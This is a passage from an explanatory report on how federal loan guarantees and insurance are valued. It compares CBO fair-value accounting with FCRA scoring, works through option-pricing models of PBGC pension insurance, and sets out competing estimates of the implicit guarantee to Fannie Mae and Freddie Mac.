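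The last column of the table shows how much the results depend on the price of risk. CBO raised and lowered the housing risk premium by a tenth and the loss multiples by 0.5. For student loans, it also varied an adjustment to borrowers' future wages, because some borrowers' payments depend on their income. If all three types of loan were at the bottom of their ranges, they would still cost about $41 billion in total. Assuming costs change in proportion to the charge for market risk, the total would become a saving only if CBO had overstated that charge more than fourfold. The result for housing is less secure, because those loans would have no net cost if the true premium were half of CBO's figure.

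These tests don't cover the possibility that CBO has compared federal loans with the wrong private ones. CBO prices loans to small businesses as if investors would treat them like corporate bonds with the same default rate, and Falkenheim acknowledges that they might not. It is also difficult to separate market risk from the premium investors demand for assets that are hard to sell. At the height of the 2008 crisis, securities backed by student loans with a 97 percent federal guarantee traded at 80 cents on the dollar, a larger discount than default risk alone can explain.

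Some fair-value estimates look odd. Federal PLUS loans to graduate students on fixed repayment plans have a subsidy rate of minus 15.1 percent even at fair value, which suggests that a private lender could make a large profit by offering the same terms. CBO says this can happen when private lenders face high costs of entering a market, or when the government can collect debts in ways they can't. It also accepts that its own inputs may be wrong. For example, the risk premium may be too low because the market has no comparable asset. That last problem would be much worse for a guarantee unlike anything investors trade.

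### The case for fair value

CBO's *Fair-Value Accounting for Federal Credit Programs* (2012) argues, as Lucas and Phaup do, that FCRA estimates understate the cost of federal lending because they leave out the market risk that taxpayers bear.

Under FCRA, the government can record a gain by buying risky loans at their market price. In the Congressional Research Service's example, the three-year loans have a fair value of $98.7 million. If the government bought them from a bank for that amount, it would value them at $101.6 million under FCRA and record an immediate gain of $2.9 million, even though it had paid no less than any other investor would. It could appear to reduce the deficit as much as it liked by buying additional risky loans.

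OMB avoided this result when Congress allowed the railroad workers' pension fund to buy shares. In its 2003 budget documents, which Falkenheim quotes, OMB assumed that the fund would earn only the Treasury rate, so that the budget would not seem to benefit from buying private assets. OMB and CBO took a similar approach in 2005 and 2006 to proposals for investing Social Security contributions in private accounts. FCRA treats loans differently, and it is hard to see why making a risky loan should reduce the deficit when buying a risky share doesn't.

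### The objection that nobody pays the charge

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research institute, objects that fair value makes loan programs appear to cost more than the government expects to spend on them. It calls the added cost a penalty that would put loans at an unfair disadvantage against other programs. Citing CBO's estimates, it puts the penalty at $22 billion a year for student loans and $9 billion for FHA mortgages. In a post on the same dispute, it adds that FCRA already uses market prices, since Treasury rates are what the government pays to borrow.

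Robert Reischauer, who directed CBO when Congress passed FCRA, wrote in 2012 that the public's dislike of risk may belong in a cost-benefit analysis but has no place in the budget. GAO also concluded in 2016 that FCRA was the better method for budget estimates.

In the worked example, if claims arrive exactly as projected, the government ends up $1.17 million ahead, but a fair-value budget will have recorded a cost of $2.22 million. The government never pays out the $3.39 million difference. GAO notes that the choice of method changes the first estimate of a program's cost but not what the program eventually costs the budget. If Congress responded to fair-value scores by making borrowers pay the full charge, the agency in the example would raise its fee to $6.22 million and make an average profit of $3.39 million from the borrowers it was meant to help.

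Supporters of fair value accept the arithmetic behind the cash objection. In its primer on the two methods, CBO says that FCRA estimates lead to deficit projections that match average cash flows in the long run, but it recommends fair value for comparing policies, such as a loan program with a grant program. Falkenheim suggests either publishing fair-value figures alongside the official ones or using them in the budget with an accounting entry that removes the charge for risk from projected debt. The cash objection is a good reason to keep that charge out of debt projections, but it doesn't show that bearing the risk costs taxpayers nothing, because the charge isn't meant to measure a cash payment.

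### Spreading the risk over taxpayers

Arrow and Lind's argument is more fundamental, because it implies that the risk itself may cost almost nothing. Suppose a guarantee produces an uncertain loss L, which the government divides equally among n taxpayers, each with an uncertain income Y. What a person would pay to get rid of a small risk is roughly a/2 times the variance it adds to their income, where a measures how much they dislike risk. Added up over all taxpayers, the cost of bearing the risk, beyond the expected loss, is

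a·Var(L)/(2n) − a·Cov(Y, L).

The first term falls towards zero as the number of taxpayers, n, grows, which is Arrow and Lind's result. The covariance in the second term, Cov(Y, L), measures whether losses and incomes move together. It is zero if they are unrelated, as Arrow and Lind assumed, and negative if losses tend to come when incomes are low. In that case the second term is a cost, and because it doesn't depend on n, spreading the loss over more people doesn't reduce it.

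Suppose 100 million taxpayers earn $80,000 each, and a guarantee has a 10 percent chance of costing $10 billion this year. The expected loss is $1 billion. With a standard coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 (so *a* = 2/80,000), the first term is about $1 million, which is negligible. If incomes are 5 percent lower when the loss occurs than when it doesn't, the second term is about $90 million.

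But the same calculation also gives critics of fair value some support. A charge of $90 million on an expected loss of $1 billion is a loss multiple of 1.09, while the multiples that CBO takes from corporate bonds start at about 2. Economists have known since the 1980s that investors demand much more for bearing market risk than simple models like this one can explain, but they still disagree about why. Part of the reason may be that averages don't show how hard a recession is on people who lose their jobs, for whom a tax increase or a cut in services would be especially painful.

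Market prices also reflect only the people who trade. *Governmental Risk Taking Under Market Imperfections* (Falkenheim 2021) models a government acting for people who can't trade, either because they aren't born yet or because they have no savings and can't borrow. So even someone who rejects Arrow and Lind's conclusion can doubt that the market price is the right charge for taxpayers.

Two other objections are weaker. One is that the government can collect debts in ways that private lenders can't, for example by withholding other federal payments from debtors. That justifies projecting higher recoveries, but it doesn't favor either score, because both use the same projections. The other is that tax revenue falls and spending on unemployment benefits rises in recessions, yet the budget adds no risk charge to either. Falkenheim replies that loans and guarantees are binding contracts, often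 for many years, whereas Congress can change tax and benefit laws. This justifies treating guarantees differently, but a budget that charges for risk in only some programs will still distort comparisons between programs.

### Legislation

Brookings (2016) reported that switching to fair value would turn a ten-year saving of $212 billion in the official budget into a cost of $120 billion for just three programs: student loans, the Export-Import Bank and single-family mortgage insurance. In April 2014, the House voted 230 to 165 to pass a bill making the switch, but the Senate didn't act on it.

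The current proposal, the Fair-Value Accounting and Budget Act (H.R. 1388), introduced in the House in 2025, is more modest. It would keep the FCRA scores but also require CBO to provide fair-value estimates and OMB to report fair-value costs to the budget committees. Similar bills in the two previous Congresses didn't become law, and in June 2025 the Congressional Research Service listed this one only as introduced. CBO already publishes fair-value estimates every year, so the bill would mostly make an existing practice a legal requirement.

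Official budget estimates already use fair value for a few programs. Congress required a market-risk adjustment for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the 2008 fund for rescuing banks and other companies. CBO uses fair value for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in its budget projections, while OMB generally records only their cash transactions with the Treasury.

H.R. 1388 covers only loans and loan guarantees, so most federal insurance would stay on a cash basis. FCRA defines a loan guarantee as a pledge to pay a debt that a non-federal borrower owes to a non-federal lender. A federal promise to pay for damage caused by a private company would not meet that definition. Unless Congress wrote a special rule, the budget might not show a cost for such a promise until the first claim.

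## Pension insurance: pricing the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation's exposure

Congress created the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) in 1974, partly because the carmaker Studebaker had failed and left many workers with sharply reduced pensions. PBGC insures defined-benefit plans, in which a private employer promises a set monthly pension and invests money to pay for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026), one program covers 18.4 million people in single-employer plans. A separate program covers 11.1 million people in multiemployer plans, which unions negotiate with several companies.

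When a company with an underfunded single-employer plan fails, PBGC takes over the plan's assets and pays the pensions, up to $93,477 a year for someone who starts drawing a pension at 65 from a plan that ends in 2026. Employers pay premiums that Congress sets. By law, the United States is not liable for PBGC's debts, so PBGC has to pay only as long as it has money. But most estimates of the insurance's value assume that Congress would not let PBGC run out of money.

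### A failed sponsor and an underfunded plan

PBGC loses money only if a plan's sponsor (the employer) fails while the plan's assets are worth less than the insured pensions. A plan can be underfunded for years without costing PBGC anything if the sponsor survives long enough to fill the gap. Lucas (2013), in *Joint Risk of DB Pension Underfunding and Sponsor Termination*, notes that analysts sometimes call the insurance a compound put option because both conditions must hold, and that the standard Black-Scholes formula can't value it accurately.

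The two events tend to happen together. Pension funds hold a lot of shares, so a recession that bankrupts sponsors also shrinks their plans' assets. Interest rates usually fall in a recession too, which raises the present value of the pensions owed.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a recession. In a recession, a sponsor has a 6 percent chance of failing and its plan is $30 million short. Otherwise, the sponsor has a 1 percent chance of failing and the plan is $5 million short. The average chance of failure is 2 percent and the average shortfall is $10 million, so an analyst who multiplied the two averages would get an expected loss of $200,000. The correct figure, in millions of dollars, is

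0.2 × 0.06 × 30 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.40,

or twice as much. Nine-tenths of that loss comes in the recession, so investors would also charge for market risk. If the risk-neutral probability of a recession were 30 percent, the fair value would be $575,000.

A plan's reported funding can also be misleading. *The Risk Exposure of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation*, a CBO paper (Kiska, Lucas and Phaup 2005), gives the example of Bethlehem Steel. In 2001 the company reported that its plan's assets covered 84 percent of its liabilities, but when the plan ended in 2003 they covered 45 percent. Companies close to bankruptcy often skip contributions, and more of their workers retire early. The rules for reporting liabilities also allowed assumptions different from those that apply when a plan ends. Bethlehem had paid nothing into the plan since 1999 and no extra premium for underfunding since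 1997. PBGC lost $3.7 billion on the plan.

### The first option models

In the early 1980s, the law seemed to let even a solvent company hand its pension plan to PBGC if it gave up the plan's assets and 30 percent of its own net worth. A settlement with AlloyTek suggested that a company could do this only once. Marcus (1987), in *Corporate Pension Policy and the Value of PBGC Insurance*, modeled this as a put option with no expiry date, which each company uses at the most profitable moment. In one of his examples, that moment comes when the assets backing the plan fall to 61 percent of its liabilities.

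In Marcus's second model, PBGC takes over a plan only when the sponsor's assets are worth no more than its debts. This is closer to how the insurance works today, because in 1986 Congress barred companies from voluntarily terminating underfunded plans unless they are in financial distress.

Marcus applied both models to 87 of the Fortune 100 companies, using data for 1982. Depending on the interest rate and how companies adjusted their contributions, the insurance was worth $6.7 billion to $20.6 billion in the first model and $5.6 billion to $22.0 billion in the second. PBGC's reserves for insured future benefits were only $1.14 billion. At the market interest rate of 12.76 percent, the underfunded plans in the sample had a combined shortfall of only $0.48 billion, so most of the insurance's value came from shortfalls that might develop later.

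Marcus also found that companies near bankruptcy had an incentive to make those shortfalls worse. They gain more from contributing as little as possible to their plans, since PBGC will cover the difference, whereas a healthy company gains from contributing as much as it can because contributions reduce its taxes.

Marcus's second model assumed that PBGC would keep the surplus if a company went bankrupt with an overfunded plan, which gave the insurance a negative value for some companies. As van Binsbergen and colleagues explain, George Pennacchi and Christopher Lewis corrected this in 1994 by valuing PBGC's promise as a put option, so that PBGC gains nothing from a surplus. If one bankrupt company's plan is $30 million short and another's has a $20 million surplus, PBGC loses $10 million in Marcus's model and $30 million in theirs. Like Marcus, they assumed that a company's assets and debts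 fluctuate and that it goes bankrupt when it becomes insolvent.

### CBO's estimate in 2005

By September 2004, a series of steel and airline bankruptcies had left the single-employer program with a deficit of $23.3 billion. Kiska and colleagues estimated the cost of future failures by simulating 1,179 listed companies. They used Merton's method to infer the value and volatility of each company's assets from its share price. They then projected the company's assets and debts and its pension plan's assets over many random paths, holding pension liabilities constant.

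A sponsor in the model fails when its assets fall below 70 percent of its debts. Kiska and colleagues adjusted the model until companies with each credit rating failed about as often as they had in the past. They raised a plan's liabilities by 20 percent when its sponsor failed, to allow for cases like Bethlehem's, and assumed that PBGC would recover 7 percent of the shortfall from the bankrupt company. After subtracting premiums and scaling up to all single-employer plans, they got these costs, in billions of dollars:

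| Failures over the next | Discounted at Treasury rates | Fair value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 32.4 | 63.4 |
| 15 years | 45.8 | 95.7 |
| 20 years | 55.0 | 118.6 |

Market risk roughly doubles the cost at every horizon. Possible outcomes are also spread very unevenly around the average. Claims from 2004 through 2014 were expected to total about $49 billion, but there was more than a 40 percent chance that they would be $15 billion or less and a 10 percent chance that they would exceed $120 billion.

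Premiums would have had to rise to 6.5 times their existing level to cover the ten-year fair value. The yearly charge would have gone from $19 to $123.50 per participant, and the extra charge for underfunded plans from $9 to $58.50 per $1,000 of underfunding. If the increase, which is 5.5 times the existing premiums, was worth $63.4 billion, the existing premiums were worth about $11.5 billion and the insurance about $75 billion. This calculation assumes that no employer would drop its plan to avoid the higher charge.

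The result was sensitive to the volatility of the sponsors' assets. Lowering it by a fifth for every company reduced the ten-year cost to $32.9 billion, and raising it by a fifth increased the cost to $98.6 billion. Assuming that companies failed when their assets fell to 75 percent of their debts, instead of 70 percent, also raised the cost by $17.3 billion.

### The exchange-option model

Van Binsbergen and colleagues didn't model the sponsors' assets at all. They took the chance of bankruptcy from bond prices and valued the shortfall separately as an exchange option, which is the right to swap one risky asset for another. The sponsor can give PBGC the plan's assets in exchange for being released from the insured pensions. If the sponsor fails s years from now, that right is worth

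p(s) = B × [K × L × N(−d2) − A × N(−d1)],

where d1 = [ln(A/(K × L)) + σ²s/2] / (σ√s) and d2 = d1 − σ√s.

A and L are forward prices, meaning the prices investors would agree on today for the plan's assets and liabilities in s years. They reflect future contributions, new pension rights and benefit payments. K is the share of liabilities that PBGC insures, and B is today's price of $1 paid in s years. N is the bell-curve probability from Merton's formula. That formula has the same structure, but with deposits in place of insured pensions and the bank's assets in place of the plan's.

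The main change is that the strike price, K × L, is itself uncertain, because the value of the pensions moves with interest rates. The volatility σ therefore measures swings in the ratio of assets to liabilities:

σ = √(σA² + σL² − 2ρσAσL),

where σA and σL are the volatilities of the assets and liabilities and ρ is their correlation. If a plan holds bonds that exactly match its pensions, σ is zero. Suppose instead that it holds only shares, with a volatility of 16.6 percent, and that its liabilities have a volatility of 10.2 percent. Then σ is 19.5 percent if the two are uncorrelated and 21.9 percent if their correlation is −0.3, roughly the historical figure for shares and bonds.

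Take a plan with assets of 80 and liabilities of 100, both in present values, of which PBGC insures 90 percent. If the sponsor failed immediately, PBGC would lose 10. If the sponsor were certain to fail in five years and σ were 15 percent, the guarantee would be worth

90 × 0.698 − 80 × 0.573 = 17.0.

Waiting raises the value because the shortfall may grow, while PBGC gains nothing if the plan ends up with a surplus.

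The sponsor may never fail, so the final step is to multiply p(s) by the risk-neutral probability of failure at each future date and add up the results:

value = ∫ f(s) × p(s) ds.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues estimated the probabilities, f(s), from credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay over Treasury rates. The yearly risk-neutral rate of failure is the spread divided by the share of their money that bondholders lose in a default. With a spread of 1.5 percentage points and a loss of 35 percent, the rate is 1.5/0.35, or about 4.3 percent a year.

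### The $358 billion estimate

The sample covered 1,601 plans with about 90 percent of all single-employer pension liabilities. Employers had discounted those liabilities at an average of 6.6 percent a year, about twice the Treasury rate. Van Binsbergen and colleagues used Treasury rates instead, on the grounds that pensions become free of default risk once the government takes them over. They assumed that the pensions had an average duration of 15 years. The lower rates raised total liabilities for all plans from $1.93 trillion to $3.22 trillion, turning a reported surplus of $20 billion into a shortfall of $1.27 trillion.

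The insurance was worth $346.2 billion for the sample. Scaling up to all plans and subtracting $27 billion for future premiums gave $357.7 billion. The figure would be $229.3 billion with a duration of 12 years and $518.1 billion with a duration of 18 years.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound because they assumed that bankruptcies are unrelated to plan funding. In the recession example above, that assumption would halve the expected loss. But other choices push the estimate up. A failure rate of 4.3 percent a year implies a 35 percent chance of failure within ten years, whereas Kiska and colleagues cite a historical ten-year default rate of 2.7 percent for investment-grade companies, which include most of the rated sponsors. Part of that gap is the price of market risk, but credit spreads also compensate investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell.

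The 35 percent loss rate comes from secured debt. Published spreads are mostly for unsecured bonds, on which investors lose more in a default, so using 35 percent probably overstates how often companies fail. At a 50 percent loss rate, the value for the sample drops from $346.2 billion to $282.5 billion. The deduction for premiums also looks too small. PBGC collected about $2.6 billion a year in 2012, so the $27 billion deduction covers only about ten years of premiums, while the model counts payouts indefinitely.

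### Why it is so much higher than CBO's figure

The $357.7 billion estimate is more than five times CBO's ten-year figure of $63.4 billion. Some of the difference arises because the exchange-option model has no end date. CBO's 20-year figure of $118.6 billion is a fairer comparison, and the one van Binsbergen and colleagues use.

The studies' different shortfalls can account for all of the remaining threefold difference. Kiska and colleagues took the liabilities that companies reported around 2003 and added 20 percent, which gives a shortfall of about $421 billion for all plans. Ten years later, at much lower interest rates, the shortfall was $1.27 trillion. In both studies the insurance is worth about 28 percent of the shortfall.

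The close match is partly a coincidence, because the studies also treat bankruptcy differently, in two ways that push their estimates in opposite directions. Kiska and colleagues fitted bankruptcy rates to historical default rates and let them rise when plan assets fell. Van Binsbergen and colleagues used the higher rates implied by bond prices but did not link them to plan assets.

The discount rate matters so much because pensions are paid far into the future. With a duration of 15 years, a one-point rise in interest rates reduces $3.22 trillion of liabilities by about $480 billion, more than the estimated value of the insurance. The same rise would reduce the value of plans' bonds, but most plans held far too few long-term bonds to offset the fall in liabilities.

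### PBGC's own model

PBGC's simulation model, the Pension Insurance Modeling System (PIMS), estimates expected losses. It projects sponsors and their plans under many economic scenarios, with assets growing at their expected returns. Lucas thinks it captures reasonably well how bankruptcies and underfunding occur together. She recommended keeping its detailed treatment of pension plans and adding risk-neutral probabilities so that it could also estimate fair value.

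In 2012, PIMS projected that the single-employer program would have an average deficit of about $32 billion in 2022, in present value. That figure includes the $29.1 billion deficit PBGC already had, so it implies that the program's finances would worsen by only about $3 billion in ten years. Van Binsbergen and colleagues contrast the projection with their own exchange-option estimate of $357.7 billion, which leaves out the existing deficit and covers failures at any future date. Because the two figures measure different things, adding market risk to PIMS would close only part of the gap.

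Mitchell, Geczy and colleagues (2013) report in *Technical Review Panel for the Pension Insurance Modeling System (PIMS)* that PIMS estimated a 15 percent chance that the program would have a surplus above $1 billion in 2022. The actual surplus was $36.6 billion.

### How the single-employer program returned to surplus

The program's finances were still poor in 2014, ten years after the data behind CBO's estimate. They then improved quickly, as these figures from Kiska and colleagues and the Congressional Research Service show, in billions of dollars:

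| End of fiscal year | Assets | Liabilities | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 39.0 | 62.3 | −23.3 |
| 2012 | 83.0 | 112.1 | −29.1 |
| 2014 | 88.0 | 107.4 | −19.3 |
| 2018 | 109.9 | 107.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 150.7 | 119.8 | 30.9 |
| 2022 | 124.4 | 87.8 | 36.6 |
| 2025 | 152.3 | 90.0 | 62.2 |

Higher premiums explain a large part of the improvement. Congress raised the charge per participant from $19 in 2005 to $42 in 2013, and later increases brought it to $111 in 2026. The charge for underfunding rose from $9 to $52 per $1,000, with a cap of $751 per participant. Before adjusting for inflation, these rates are close to those Kiska and colleagues calculated as fair in 2005. PBGC collected $4.1 billion in single-employer premiums in 2025. Premiums of $4 billion a year would have brought in $52 billion between 2012 and 2025, while the program's finances improved by $91.3 billion.

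Market conditions also improved PBGC's finances. It had no investment losses from 2009 to 2021, and rising share prices strengthened the plans it insured. When interest rates rose sharply in 2022, PBGC's assets fell by $26.3 billion but its liabilities fell by $32.0 billion, so its surplus grew even though the year was bad for investors.

The effect of funding rules is harder to isolate. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 generally required employers to close funding gaps in their plans within seven years, but Congress later relaxed the requirements several times. Kiska and colleagues had estimated that giving employers two more years to close a gap would cost PBGC $3.4 billion over ten years, which suggests such changes matter less than premiums or markets.

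PBGC also took over fewer failed plans. The average fell from 111 a year from 2005 to 2014, with a peak of 193 in 2009, to 44 a year from 2015 to 2024. Some of the decline was luck, since no long recession followed the one that ended in 2009. But the pool of insured plans was also shrinking. Employers filed to close about 28,000 fully funded plans between 2005 and 2024, often by buying annuities from insurance companies, and those plans can no longer fail at PBGC's expense.

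The $62.2 billion surplus doesn't directly contradict the $357.7 billion estimate, because PBGC's accounts cover plans that have already failed or probably will soon, while the estimate covers all later failures and includes a charge for market risk. Still, PBGC's total obligations in 2025 for all the plans it had taken over since 1974 were only a quarter of that estimate. In PBGC's latest projections, the program does not run out of money within ten years in any scenario.

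### The multiemployer rescue

PBGC lends money to multiemployer plans that have run out of assets, rather than taking them over, and it doesn't expect to be repaid. The guarantee is much lower than for single-employer plans, at $12,870 a year for someone with 30 years of service.

In 2005 Kiska and colleagues judged multiemployer plans much less risky for PBGC, because the guarantee was low and the employers in each plan were jointly responsible for funding it. PBGC's liability for these plans was then $1.3 billion, and the estimates of future cost left them out. When one employer fails, the remaining employers take on its pensions, which protects PBGC. But if a whole industry declines, the burden falls on fewer and fewer companies. A model that prices each sponsor's bankruptcy separately does not capture this risk.

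By 2013 some experts on the PIMS review panel thought that multiemployer plans might be the greater danger. Mitchell and colleagues report that PIMS was projecting an average deficit of $26 billion, in present value, for PBGC's multiemployer program in 2022. In 2014 PBGC recognized that several large plans were heading for insolvency, and the program's liabilities jumped from $10.0 billion to $44.2 billion. By 2019 the program had a deficit of $65.2 billion and only $2.9 billion in assets. PBGC expected it to run out of money in the mid-2020s.

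The American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 gives struggling multiemployer plans enough money to pay full benefits through 2051. PBGC estimated the total at $74 billion to $91 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. By the end of September 2025, PBGC had approved $74.1 billion for 174 plans and was reviewing requests for another $3.6 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

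The rescue cost more than the guarantee alone would have, because it pays full pensions, even above PBGC's limit, and restores benefits that plans had already cut. Plans don't have to repay the money, which comes from general tax revenue. Before the rescue, PBGC had no legal claim on that revenue.

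## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: valuing an unwritten guarantee

The law spells out what PBGC guarantees. By contrast, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that dominate the American mortgage market, had to tell investors that the federal government did not back their securities, but most investors assumed that it did. Economists call this an implicit guarantee, meaning support that investors expect from a government that has not legally promised it.

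### Two businesses and a disclaimer

Fannie Mae began in 1938 as a federal agency and became a shareholder-owned company in 1968. Congress created Freddie Mac in 1970. Both buy mortgages from banks and other lenders rather than lending to home buyers themselves, and the law mostly limits them to loans below a certain size ($333,700 in 2004).

The companies put most of these mortgages into pools. They sell investors claims on each pool, called mortgage-backed securities, and promise to cover losses if homeowners default. In the early 2000s they charged about 0.2 percent a year for this guarantee. They kept other mortgages as investments and borrowed to pay for them, which exposed them to changes in interest rates as well as to defaults. At the end of 2004 they had $1.7 trillion of debt and guaranteed $2.3 trillion of securities that other investors held. Their minimum capital requirement was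 only 2.5 percent of assets plus 0.45 percent of guarantees.

Investors had good reasons to ignore the disclaimer. In *Assessing the Public Costs and Benefits of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, a CBO study, Phaup (1996) argues that other laws implied the federal backing that the disclaimer seemed to deny. The companies paid no state or local income tax and did not have to register their securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Treasury could lend each of them $2.25 billion, and the government accepted their debt as collateral for federal deposits at banks. There was also a precedent from the early 1980s, when investors kept lending to Fannie Mae at fairly low rates even though high interest rates had made it economically insolvent.

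### The funding advantage

The first way to value the guarantee is to ask how much it saves the companies in interest. The analyst compares their yields with those of similar private borrowers and multiplies the difference by the amount they have borrowed. Phaup estimated that in 1995 the companies saved about 0.7 percentage points on $384 billion of debt and 0.4 points on $945 billion of mortgage-backed securities. In billions of dollars, that is

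384 × 0.007 + 945 × 0.004 = 2.7 + 3.8 = 6.5.

Phaup estimated that $4.4 billion of this reached home buyers, because the companies lowered mortgage rates by 0.35 percentage points on the $1,249 billion of mortgages they financed. The companies kept the remaining $2.1 billion, which made up 42 percent of their pre-tax profits.

CBO changed the calculation in 2001. In *Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs*, Lucas and Phaup counted only the securities issued in a given year but included the interest savings on those securities in later years. They also added the value of the tax and regulatory exemptions. They estimated the 2000 subsidy to the two companies at $10.6 billion, of which borrowers received $6.7 billion and shareholders and other stakeholders kept $3.9 billion.

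That result assumes the companies don't replace the new securities when the mortgages behind them are paid off. If they do, the subsidy lasts much longer, and CBO's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* put it at more than $46 billion for 2003, about twice its main estimate. Both figures include the subsidy to the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders to banks.

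*The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (Passmore 2005) values 25 years of savings on the companies' existing and future debt. Passmore, a Federal Reserve economist, estimated an average funding advantage of 0.4 percentage points, which saves $5.6 billion in the first year on $1.4 trillion of debt. In his simulations, debt growth nearly offsets discounting, so 25 years of savings are worth about $131 billion, or 23 times the first year's amount. Mortgage guarantees, tax exemptions and other privileges bring the total to $149 billion, and 80 percent of his simulations fall between $122 billion and $182 billion.

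Passmore found that much less of the subsidy reached borrowers than CBO's 2001 study had estimated. He calculated that the companies lowered mortgage rates by only 0.07 percentage points, compared with CBO's 0.25, and saved a typical borrower $63 a year after tax. Both estimates start from the gap between rates on mortgages the companies could buy and rates on "jumbo" loans, which were too large for them. CBO attributed most of that gap to the companies, while Passmore used a statistical model that allowed for other differences between the loans. He estimated that shareholders kept $79 billion after tax, about two-thirds of the companies' stock market value.

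Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac disputed these findings. Freddie Mac cited a report by James Miller and James Pearce that put the savings to American families at $8 billion to $23 billion a year, far more than CBO's figure. The companies argued that they lowered rates on all mortgages of eligible size, including those they didn't buy. Passmore replied that a lender in a competitive market would have no reason to use its gain from selling one mortgage to lower the rate on another.

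### The dispute over comparison firms

The estimated funding advantage also depends on which private companies the analyst uses for comparison. No private company had the same business, so CBO used 70 large banking firms with credit ratings of A or AA, and Passmore used financial companies rated AA or AAA. Lucas and Phaup acknowledged that most of their firms had lower ratings than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which could exaggerate the advantage. But many of the comparison firms were banks with federal deposit insurance, which may have lowered their borrowing costs and made the advantage look smaller.

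The right comparison is with a company as risky as Fannie Mae would have been without federal support, but nobody could observe that level of risk. Credit rating agencies published "stand-alone" ratings meant to exclude the support. In April 2008, five months before the government took over both companies, Standard & Poor's stand-alone rating was still AA−. If the companies were much weaker than that rating implied, firms rated AA were too safe a comparison, and the subsidy was larger than these studies found.

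Funding advantages also measure more than protection against default. Investors accepted lower yields partly because the companies' debt was easy to sell and banks could hold less capital against it. Other firms would have paid for those privileges, so an estimate of what the government gave away should include them, though an estimate of its expected losses on defaults should not.

### The guarantee as a put option

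Lucas and McDonald (2006), in *An options-based approach to evaluating the risk of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, estimated the value of the default protection alone, using Merton's put option. They worked back from share prices at the end of 2004 to the value and volatility of each company's assets. Dollar amounts are in billions:

| | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of shares | 68.9 | 50.7 |
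| Share volatility | 30% | 30% |
| Book value of debt | 945.0 | 731.7 |
| Average maturity of debt | 2.65 years | 3.05 years |
| Inferred value of assets | 1,026.2 | 793.7 |
| Inferred asset volatility | 2.06% | 1.92% |

The asset volatility is low because the shares were worth only about 7 percent of Fannie Mae's assets, so a 2 percent change in the value of the assets moved the share price by about 30 percent. The 30 percent is a long-run average of Fannie Mae's share volatility, which had ranged from 17 to 60 percent since 1996.

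Lucas and McDonald then simulated 20,000 possible paths for each company. In the simulation, the companies gradually adjust their debt towards 93 percent of their assets. Every quarter, the regulator closes a company if its assets are worth less than 98 percent of its debt. If assets fall to 101 percent of debt, the volatility of the assets quadruples, to allow for market turmoil and the kind of gambling that Ruud assumed at weak banks.

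The guarantee was worth $7.9 billion over ten years and $28 billion over 25. Fannie Mae had a 6.4 percent real probability of failing within ten years and a 15.2 percent risk-neutral probability. These are the results when one assumption changes at a time, in billions of dollars. The last column shows a loss so large that it had only a 0.5 percent chance of being exceeded:

| Assumption | Ten-year value, both companies | Extreme loss, Fannie Mae |
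|---|---|---|
| Base case | 7.9 | 74 |
| Asset volatility of 2.5% | 16.8 | 100 |
| Asset volatility of 3% | 27.5 | 126 |
| No rise in volatility in distress | 6.7 | 31 |
| Sixfold rise in volatility in distress | 8.2 | 96 |
| Target debt of 91% of assets | 2.9 | 54 |
| Target debt of 95% of assets | 17.8 | 97 |
| Closure when assets fall to 97% of debt | 7.2 | 85 |
| Closure when assets fall to 99% of debt | 7.0 | 52 |

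An increase in volatility of about half a percentage point doubles the value of the guarantee. The assumption about distress has little effect on the value but triples the extreme loss, from $31 billion to $96 billion. That assumption would also be almost impossible to check against past data, because distress is so rare and brief in the simulations that a sixfold rise in volatility during distress increases Fannie Mae's average volatility only from 2.06 to 2.10 percent.

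Closure rules also affect the extreme loss much more than the value of the guarantee. A stricter rule reduces the loss from each failure but also closes some companies that would have recovered. Over 25 years, checking Fannie Mae monthly instead of twice a year raises its probability of failure from 17 to 23 percent and cuts the extreme loss from $121 billion to $54 billion, while the value falls only from $17.8 billion to $16.7 billion. In Pyle's model of bank insurance, by contrast, late closure greatly raised the value of the guarantee.

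Lucas and McDonald (2010), in *Valuing Government Guarantees*, repeated the valuation with data for the end of 2005 and estimated that the guarantee was worth $65 billion over 20 years. The ten-year value was $23.6 billion, three times the earlier result. A fair premium would have been 0.23 to 0.27 percent of the companies' debt each year.

Fannie Mae's shares had lost nearly 30 percent of their value in the meantime, which explains part of the increase. Lucas and McDonald also now assumed that the companies reduced excess debt at a rate of 3 percent a year instead of 40 percent, and that they stayed open until their debt exceeded their assets by 7 to 13 percent. The slower debt reduction made the model's share values fit the actual ones better.

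In the later model, the cost of the guarantee rises quickly as a company weakens. If Fannie Mae's assets had been worth 10 percent less, the 20-year value of its guarantee would have risen from $35 billion to $73 billion, and the fair premium would have tripled to 0.81 percent.

### Why the two methods disagree

Over 25 years, Passmore puts the subsidy at $149 billion, more than five times Lucas and McDonald's first estimate of $28 billion. Part of the gap arises because Passmore's figure includes privileges other than default protection. Lucas and McDonald also point out that a company with a free guarantee has something to lose by defaulting, so its shareholders may put up with losses that would lead the owners of an ordinary company to default. Yields on ordinary companies' debt therefore overstate the cost to the government.

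The option estimates may also be too low. Lucas and McDonald tested this by adding a 3 percent chance each year that assets would suddenly lose 5 percent of their value, but the $65 billion estimate rose only to about $71 billion. The model's treatment of mortgage-backed securities may be a more serious problem. Its strike price is the companies' own debt, so the $2.3 trillion of securities they guaranteed affects the result only through the share price. If shareholders thought a national fall in house prices was very unlikely, the estimate would reflect that belief.

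The debate also had few neutral participants. Lucas and McDonald observed that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had commissioned many of the studies with low estimates, while federal agencies had produced those with high estimates.

### Two million dollars on a trillion

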